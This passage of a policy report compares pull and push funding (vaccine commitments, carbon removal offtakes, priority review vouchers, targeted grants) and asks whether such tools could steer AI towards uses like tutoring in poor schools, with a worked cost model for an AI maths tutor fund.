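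|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal commitment | One vaccine on sale, others in late trials | Deliver doses |
| Covid-19 purchase agreements | No vaccine for the disease, but some usable methods | Usually deliver doses, often with some money up front |
| Frontier's carbon removal commitment | A dozen or so companies with little output | Usually remove carbon dioxide |
| Tropical disease vouchers | Anything from a decades-old drug to none | Win US approval |

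In 2020 rich countries ordered Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. Most of these contracts reserved doses of one company's vaccine for one buyer, whereas an advance market commitment is open to any product that meets a specification. People often call the Covid-19 contracts advance market commitments too, but *The devil’s in the detail*, a study of pandemic finance, treats advance purchase commitments as a separate tool.

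The contracts are weak evidence of how far a promise to buy can redirect research, because governments also paid for trials and factories (push funding) and the pandemic gave scientists many other reasons to change what they worked on. Gavi also set up a commitment for poorer countries, as part of the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. Companies were already developing vaccines for rich customers, so this commitment was mostly a way to get doses to people who would otherwise have waited longer.

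### Frontier's carbon removal contracts

Frontier is a better test of a distant target. It buys permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air on behalf of companies such as Stripe, Google and Shopify. It began in 2022 with a plan to spend $1 billion by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announced funding that brought the total commitment to $1.8 billion.

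Most of the money goes into offtake agreements, under which Frontier's buyers pay an agreed price if and when a supplier removes the carbon. Frontier also offers younger companies push funding through research grants and prepaid purchases. Frontier (2025) announced an offtake deal in which buyers agreed to pay $31.3 million to Planetary, a company that adds alkaline minerals to seawater. Planetary is to remove 115,211 tons between 2026 and 2030, at about $272 a ton.

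Frontier's *Progress* page gives these totals for October 2026:

| | Total | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money contracted | $679 million | $101 million |
| Tons contracted | 1,835,427 | 243,300 |
| Tons delivered | 91,837 | 63,800 |
| Average price per contracted ton | $370 | $415 |

Suppliers have delivered 5% of the contracted tons of carbon removal, partly because many deliveries aren't due yet. More than two-thirds of the delivered tons have arrived since November 2025. Frontier warns that some of the rest may never arrive. The average price hasn't fallen, possibly because recent contracts involve more expensive methods. Frontier expects the main methods eventually to cost between $60 and $300 a ton.

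The carbon removal field has grown. Frontier counts hundreds of companies in it today and says more than 350 other corporate buyers have entered the market since 2022. But there is no comparison group, and governments were adopting policies to support carbon removal over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the growth Frontier caused.

The best evidence of additionality is that Frontier's buyers were the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies they paid in advance, and the first to sign an offtake agreement with nine of 11 others, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2024*. Some of those companies might have found another customer later, but this is still stronger evidence of redirection than the pneumococcal pilot offers, because most of the suppliers had no market.

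### Vouchers for neglected diseases

In 2007 the US Congress created the priority review voucher, a reward that doesn't require a government budget. A company receives one when it wins FDA approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed tropical disease. The voucher entitles it to a faster review of any other drug, with a target of six months instead of ten. The company can also sell the voucher, and a buyer with a potential bestseller will pay a lot for four extra months of sales. Congress later added vouchers for rare childhood diseases and for drugs against threats such as chemical weapons. Vouchers sold for about $67 million to $350 million up to 2019, according to *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress.

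GAO found few studies of the vouchers' effects, and most of those found little or no effect. In one, Jain and colleagues (2017) found no increase in the number of new tropical disease drugs entering clinical trials. All seven drug developers GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, and one called them pivotal. Developers have an interest in keeping the programme, but a small non-profit developer told GAO that it relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available.

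Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, got a more hopeful result by including projects that hadn't yet reached human trials. Companies started an average of 21 projects a year on the most widespread tropical diseases from 2000 to 2006, and 53 a year from 2007 to 2016. For rarer tropical diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12. Projects on other infectious diseases also increased, so the vouchers may explain only part of the rise. A statistical comparison with those diseases suggested that the vouchers had an effect, mainly for the rarer tropical diseases, but the researchers, who work at the FDA, weren't fully confident in their model.

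Both results can be right. Vouchers may have prompted companies to start more laboratory projects, few of which reached a trial.

Many vouchers went to drugs that already existed. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, examined all 14 tropical disease vouchers awarded up to 2024. About half the products were already used in an affected country before the FDA approved them. Doctors had used benznidazole against Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, since 1971, and its developers received a voucher in 2017. India had approved miltefosine in 2002. Knight Therapeutics compiled existing studies of the drug, won FDA approval in 2014 and sold the voucher for $125 million.

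A voucher also doesn't oblige the company to make the drug affordable or register it where people need it. Miltefosine has often been in short supply since its approval, and Goh and colleagues report that its registration has lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America. Bedaquiline, a new drug for resistant tuberculosis, was more successful. It earned a voucher and has since reached about 800,000 patients, though charities and the US government also supported it.

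### Prizes

A voucher is in effect a prize, because it rewards a result whether or not anyone uses the product. Governments have offered prizes for centuries. In 1714 Britain promised up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison spent decades building a timekeeper that could do it. He then argued with the officials in charge for years, and received the last of his money in 1773, after Parliament stepped in. His case shows that a prize can keep an inventor working towards a goal, and that the hold-up problem can persist despite a public promise. But one famous success is weak evidence about prizes in general, since people tend to forget the prizes that nobody won.

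The risk of failure makes a prize worth much less than its face value. If a voucher sells for $100 million and one project in ten succeeds, a company can expect an average of $10 million per project, and only after years of spending. Kerr and colleagues found that 85% of the 523 tropical disease projects that companies started after the voucher law had failed or were still in the laboratory. They warn that companies may lose interest if failure rates stay high. A small company that can't pay for the research may need a grant, however large the prize.

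### When did pull funding work?

Pull funding has worked best when the product was nearly ready and the main obstacle was that the people who needed it couldn't pay. Funders could then describe what they wanted and check that they had received it. This was harder for carbon removal, which in 2022 had no independent registries to verify permanent removal.

Companies also had to believe they would be paid. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the World Bank signed a binding agreement to pay out the $1.5 billion and, as Gavi's *How it works* explains, held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet. Suppliers therefore didn't have to rely on six donors keeping their promises for a decade.

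Paying for use as well as invention helped. Gavi's suppliers earned money only when countries ordered the vaccine, and those countries had to contribute about $0.20 a dose. This protects donors from paying for something useless. If scientists wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, nobody would order a malaria vaccine, even one that met every technical requirement. But the charge may have done more harm than good for a vaccine that everyone knew was useful. By Kremer and colleagues' most demanding calculation, dropping the charge would have been worthwhile if doing so had raised the number of vaccinated children by 5%. India, which didn't start using the vaccine until 2017, could have raised that number by about 53%.

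Demand also has to continue after the subsidy ends. Gavi's contracts run until 2029, but countries lose its support as they grow richer and may then struggle to afford the vaccine. Frontier expects carbon removal to eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year, far more than its members can spend. It now favours projects in places where governments seem likely to take over as buyers.

The evidence is much thinner for distant targets. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)* proposes a commitment for early-stage tuberculosis drugs, with prices that depend on how well a drug works and what each country can afford. A funder would also have to decide how many winners to pay. Reserving money for later entrants encourages competition, as it did with the Serum Institute, but it reduces the reward for being first, and that reward matters most when no product exists.

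Political pressures tend to favour commitments for products that are easier to develop. Companies with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby for a commitment, and politicians prefer results that arrive while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes build support for those that may take decades.

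## Could these funding mechanisms redirect AI?

Grants and purchase commitments could probably move some AI developers towards neglected uses, such as tutoring in poor schools. They are much less likely to change which general-purpose models the largest companies build. Most public and charitable money for AI is push funding, and the best evidence on how well such funding redirects research comes from medicine.

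### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets researchers propose almost any topic, but it also sets money aside for calls for proposals on subjects it thinks they neglect. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. He compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier papers and looked at who applied, accounting for the extra competition that larger pots of money attract.

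Scientists strongly preferred calls for proposals that were close to their existing work. To move one standard deviation further from it, they would need about four times as much expected grant money. An early summary of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. The resulting change in research is small. In an example from Myers, a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys next works on a vaccine for the monkey relative of HIV instead of one for dengue.

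Targeted calls still seem to have been worth the money. According to lecture slides by Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, winners kept working in their new area, and the calls produced at least as many papers as open grants did. The published study suggests that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost. But these results are based on paper counts, and more papers on a neglected disease don't guarantee that patients benefit.

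AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect than biomedical researchers. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas someone who trains models on medical scans can often use the same computers and much of the same code to train models on photographs of crops. But AI researchers can earn a lot at companies, so funders have to offer them more. Nobody seems to have repeated Myers's estimate for AI.

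### Where the results end up

Even when a grant changes a scientist's topic, other people may use the results for something else. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced NIH grants to the company patents that built on them. Simply comparing funding and patenting across research areas would have been misleading, because the NIH may give more money to areas that were about to produce inventions anyway.

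They got around this by using the luck in how grants are awarded. A scientific committee scores each application, and each disease institute then funds the best-ranked ones until its budget runs out. Suppose ten applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the cut-off. On average five would get money, so if seven do, the area gets two extra grants for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is.

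An extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 5.3, though a simpler method gives a similar, more precise result. Separate estimates by disease show 1.4 more patents in the area the grant was meant for and 2.2 more in other areas, which don't add up to 2.7 because they were estimated separately. The study also found no sign that public money merely replaced what companies would have spent.

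Narrower instructions don't prevent this. The US Department of Energy gives small companies grants to invent particular things, and some states top up the awards. Myers and Lanahan used the top-ups to work out what the extra money produced. Myers reports that only 37% of the resulting patents closely matched the topic the department had asked for.

In medicine, these spillovers are mostly welcome, since a cancer grant that leads to a diabetes drug still helps patients. In AI they could be welcome or unwelcome, because a funder can choose the subject of a grant but has little control over who uses the results. A public grant for finding tumours in scans might improve image recognition in general, which would help crop apps and also the surveillance technology in the patents that Kalluri and colleagues studied.

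### Grants and free access for AI

Targeted grants for AI have become common:

- The Gates Foundation and Anthropic have promised $200 million over four years for AI in health, education and economic mobility, much of it aimed at poorer countries. Part of Anthropic's contribution is staff time and credits for using Claude, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic joins Gates Foundation on $200m health AI pledge*.
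- The European Commission's *AI for Public Good* (2025) invited bids for AI that reads cancer scans or helps to run electricity grids.
- Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI programme offered grants of about $1.3 million to $12 million for valuable datasets and automated laboratories, as described in the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026).

Supporters say grants can fill the gaps that investors leave. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Education* argues that investors favour tools that could quickly become profitable over those that help pupils learn. Renaissance Philanthropy advises donors on such projects, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is consistent with education's tiny share of private AI investment.

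Grants probably lead to the most additional work when they pay for something that nobody can sell. A grant for an open AI maths tutor, listed by Granted AI, also covers benchmarks and other tools for checking whether AI helps pupils learn. Any developer could use these for free, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. A grant to a start-up that already has investors is more likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway.

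Publicly funded models are harder to judge. Spain funded ALIA, a family of open language models that covers Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. Companies already have good reason to build models that work well in Spanish, so the public money probably makes more difference for Basque. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani praise the project but argue that public money is only a start, because others will steer a system unless the public also controls it and decides its purpose.

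Some funders give access to AI tools or computers instead of money. In July 2026 the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, announced that 2,000 public health workers would try AI tools using licences that Anthropic and OpenAI had donated (CHAI (2026)). The Massachusetts AI Hub's *Accelerating Applied AI in Massachusetts* describes awards whose winners can use shared computers and will release models and data openly, though several also plan to sell products.

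Free access can change who uses AI, but it has less influence on what developers build. It probably makes the most difference where an agency has skilled staff and a useful project but couldn't have paid for the tools. A donated licence costs the company much less than its list price and may win a paying customer later, so a dollar of donated licences is weaker evidence of effort than a dollar of grants.

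### Prizes and government purchasing

The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, announced in the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), is a competition that will fund one project to train a large European model. It is push funding rather than a prize in the economic sense, because the winner gets support for a plan instead of a reward for a finished model. Its main purpose is to make Europe less dependent on foreign models.

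Governments could also redirect AI through what they buy. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning British think tank, supports this. It cites an earlier analysis by the institute, which found that 85% of AI applications aim at general process improvements and only 15% at specific problems in a particular sector. This suggests that developers prefer products they can sell to almost anyone, though such products can also benefit the public, for example by improving a hospital's scheduling.

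Powell and Jung want governments to pay for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of for software licences. They concede that few governments have the skills to write such contracts for new technology. NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions* takes the more usual approach of listing approved suppliers from which health bodies can buy AI. This makes purchasing easier but doesn't guarantee a sale to a supplier that solves a particular problem.

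Another proposal is to create demand through regulation. A government could require a rising share of data centres to use AI to shift their electricity use away from peak hours, much as Britain requires carmakers to sell a rising share of zero-emission cars. Much of this AI use could be additional if few data centres would adopt it voluntarily. The requirement needs no subsidy, but companies and their customers bear the cost, and it works only where a regulator can specify what it wants.

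CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* also argues that American policy should do more to stimulate demand, because most of the money has gone into building general-purpose models. But its goal is a mass market for AI, which could consist mostly of commercial uses.

England's plan for AI tutors combines several of these ideas. The government wants companies and teachers to develop tools together, test them in schools in 2026 and offer the successful ones nationally from 2027. It says the tools could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year (*EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). Bidders had to explain how their product would benefit these pupils, so companies qualify by their stated purpose (Schools Week, *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners*).

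The sums are small. An early notice from the Department for Education estimated the value at £1.5 million before tax over about two years, or £3.33 for each of the 450,000 pupils. DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, an award notice from Britain's technology ministry, describes up to eight identical research and development contracts. If the £1.5 million covers all eight, each company gets less than £190,000. That could persuade a company to adapt its product to the English curriculum, but it would hardly pay for a new one. The prospect of selling to every school may matter more to bidders, though the government only hopes to offer the tools nationally and has made no binding promise to buy them.

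Researchers quoted by Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, say the evidence on AI tutoring is still at an early stage. Sarah Hannafin of the school leaders' union NAHT welcomes teachers' involvement but says that AI alone is unlikely to close the gap between rich and poor pupils, and that closing it will need more money for staff (Newswav's *AI tutoring to be introduced across UK schools*).

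### Has anyone made an advance market commitment for AI?

No funder appears to have made an advance market commitment for an AI product. Powell and Jung mention such commitments as a way to support domestic AI start-ups, mainly to reduce the power of the largest companies. A government could meet such a commitment by buying office software, so it would not necessarily shift AI toward public-benefit uses.

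The most detailed recent list of proposed pull funding comes from the Market Shaping Accelerator, a group that designs such schemes. Its director describes the list in a post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The proposals would cost $10–12 billion in total and include antiviral drugs, a test for infections in newborns, sensors for unsafe water and a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock. None is for an AI product, although the post is addressed to people who have become rich from AI.

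According to the director, such commitments remain rare because they are expensive and slow to design, and few institutions can run them. The group never tried to raise money for the antivirals, despite an estimated benefit of about $1,000 per dollar, because the $3.5 billion price seemed too high. The director proposes a permanent "AMC bank" that would write standard contracts, hold the money and arrange independent checks.

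AI companies could still win some of this money. One proposal offers $30 million to $50 million for showing that an existing drug works against a neglected disease, and a team could use AI to search for candidates. Because the funder pays for the result, it doesn't have to guess whether AI is the best way to get it. Similarly, a funder who wants better maths results in schools should consider letting human tutors compete for the money too.

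### A purchase commitment for an AI tutor

*Experimental Evidence on the Impact of an AI-Math Tutor* (2024), a study in Ghana, notes that good tutors are scarce and expensive in many poorer countries. Yet education receives less than 2% of venture capital in Africa, which TechCabal's *Rethinking African edtech* (2025) blames on companies building flashy technology before they have found a customer. A purchase commitment would give these companies a customer in advance.

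Suppose a fund promises to buy an AI maths tutor for ten-year-olds in low-income schools. These terms and costs are invented:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Test of success | After a school year, pupils offered the tutor score at least 0.1 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils without it |
| Payment per pupil per year | $15 ($14 from the fund, $1 from the school) |
| Most the fund will buy | 2 million pupil-years, at a cost of $28 million |
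| Developer's cost before passing | $6 million |
| Developer's running cost | $5 per pupil per year |
| Chance of passing | One in three |

A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The school's $1 is there to discourage schools from signing up for something they won't use. To break even on average, the developer needs to expect this many sales if it passes:

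Pupil-years = cost before passing ÷ [chance of passing × (payment − running cost)]

$6 million ÷ [⅓ × ($15 − $5)] = 1.8 million

The fund's 2 million pupil-years would therefore be just enough for one developer. If two passed and split the sales, each would sell only 1 million, and a developer who expected that would not take part. The fund would also have to guarantee most of the quantity, because otherwise the developer's sales would depend on schools having the devices, electricity and teaching time to use its product. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* notes that most AI products for education are better suited to richer places.

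The break-even point depends heavily on how much is already built. A company that already sells an AI tutor to rich families might spend only $1 million adapting it, and would then need 300,000 pupil-years to break even. Most of the $28 million would buy access for poor pupils and would fund little new research. That could still be a good use of the money, but the fund should pay less for it.

A company could pass the test without helping pupils much, or at all:

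| How it could pass | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Drill pupils in the types of question on the test | Write new questions each year and test the pupils again a year later |
| Take time away from reading lessons | Fix the timetable and test reading as well |
| Discourage weak pupils from taking part | Count everyone who was offered the tutor |
| Send staff to help during the trial, then withdraw them | Retest a random sample of the schools that the fund pays for |
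| Switch to a cheaper model after passing | Repeat the trial after any major change |

A product could also pass by luck. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial of an AI assistant for human tutors that covered 1,013 pupils in nine schools. In a trial of that size, with half the pupils picked at random to get the AI tutor, a useless product would appear to have an effect of at least 0.1 standard deviations about 6% of the time. If eight companies each entered a useless product, the chance that at least one passed would be about 37%.

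With 4,000 pupils in each trial, that chance falls below 1%. Picking whole schools at random, which stops pupils from sharing the tutor with classmates in the comparison group, would require even more pupils. A fund that saved money on the trials could easily spend $28 million on a tutor that doesn't work.

### How AI differs from drugs

A drug for a neglected disease may not exist unless someone pays for it, but companies will build the general-purpose model inside an AI tutor anyway, for other customers. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than 1,400 times the size of the tutor fund. The fund could influence a tutor's curriculum and languages, and whether it works on a cheap phone, but it wouldn't change how OpenAI trains its next model.

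This makes pull funding look more promising for AI applications than for AI research. Like the pneumococcal vaccine, many AI applications are nearly finished products whose intended users can't pay. But someone else may soon offer a nearly finished product without a subsidy. A fund could reduce the risk of paying unnecessarily by comparing the tutor with a free chatbot instead of with no AI.

AI products also change faster than contracts. Gavi's vaccine suppliers promised to deliver essentially the same product for ten years, whereas an AI developer may replace its model before a one-year school trial ends. It is therefore better for a contract to specify a result than a technology, but the fund still has to check whether the new version works as well.

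Prices are just as hard to set in advance. If the tutor's running cost fell from $5 to $1 per pupil-year after the contract was signed, the developer would gain an extra $8 million over 2 million pupil-years. The fund could lower the payment as costs fall, but the developer would then have less reason to cut them.

Most AI products have no equivalent of FDA approval. Powell and Jung observe that some health AI is tightly regulated, while wellbeing apps face few standards. An AI tutor needs no regulator's approval, so a funder can't rely on approval as evidence that the tutor raises test scores and has to pay for trials itself. Powell and Jung would require independent audits for high-risk AI, which could create a group of companies able to do this kind of testing.

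The lack of a regulator also rules out some tools. A government can't reward an AI developer with a faster review if no review is required. It could offer a tax credit for "public-benefit AI", but if no one checked which products qualified, companies could relabel ordinary ones, much as some drug makers labeled subsets of common diseases as rare diseases.

The Market Shaping Accelerator's entire list would cost about 3% of what private investors put into AI companies in 2025. No plausible subsidy could outbid them across the whole field. The comparison is less discouraging in a neglected area. AI companies in education technology raised $1.44 billion worldwide that year. The tutor fund alone equals about 2% of that, and probably a much larger share of what goes to tools for poor schools.

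Charities could eventually offer far more. CGD expects the AI boom to generate $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending. A tenth of the lower figure would be more than twice the private investment in education AI. With that much money, there might instead be a shortage of people who understand both AI and teaching. If a new fund hired them away from charities that were already building AI tutors, pupils would gain little.
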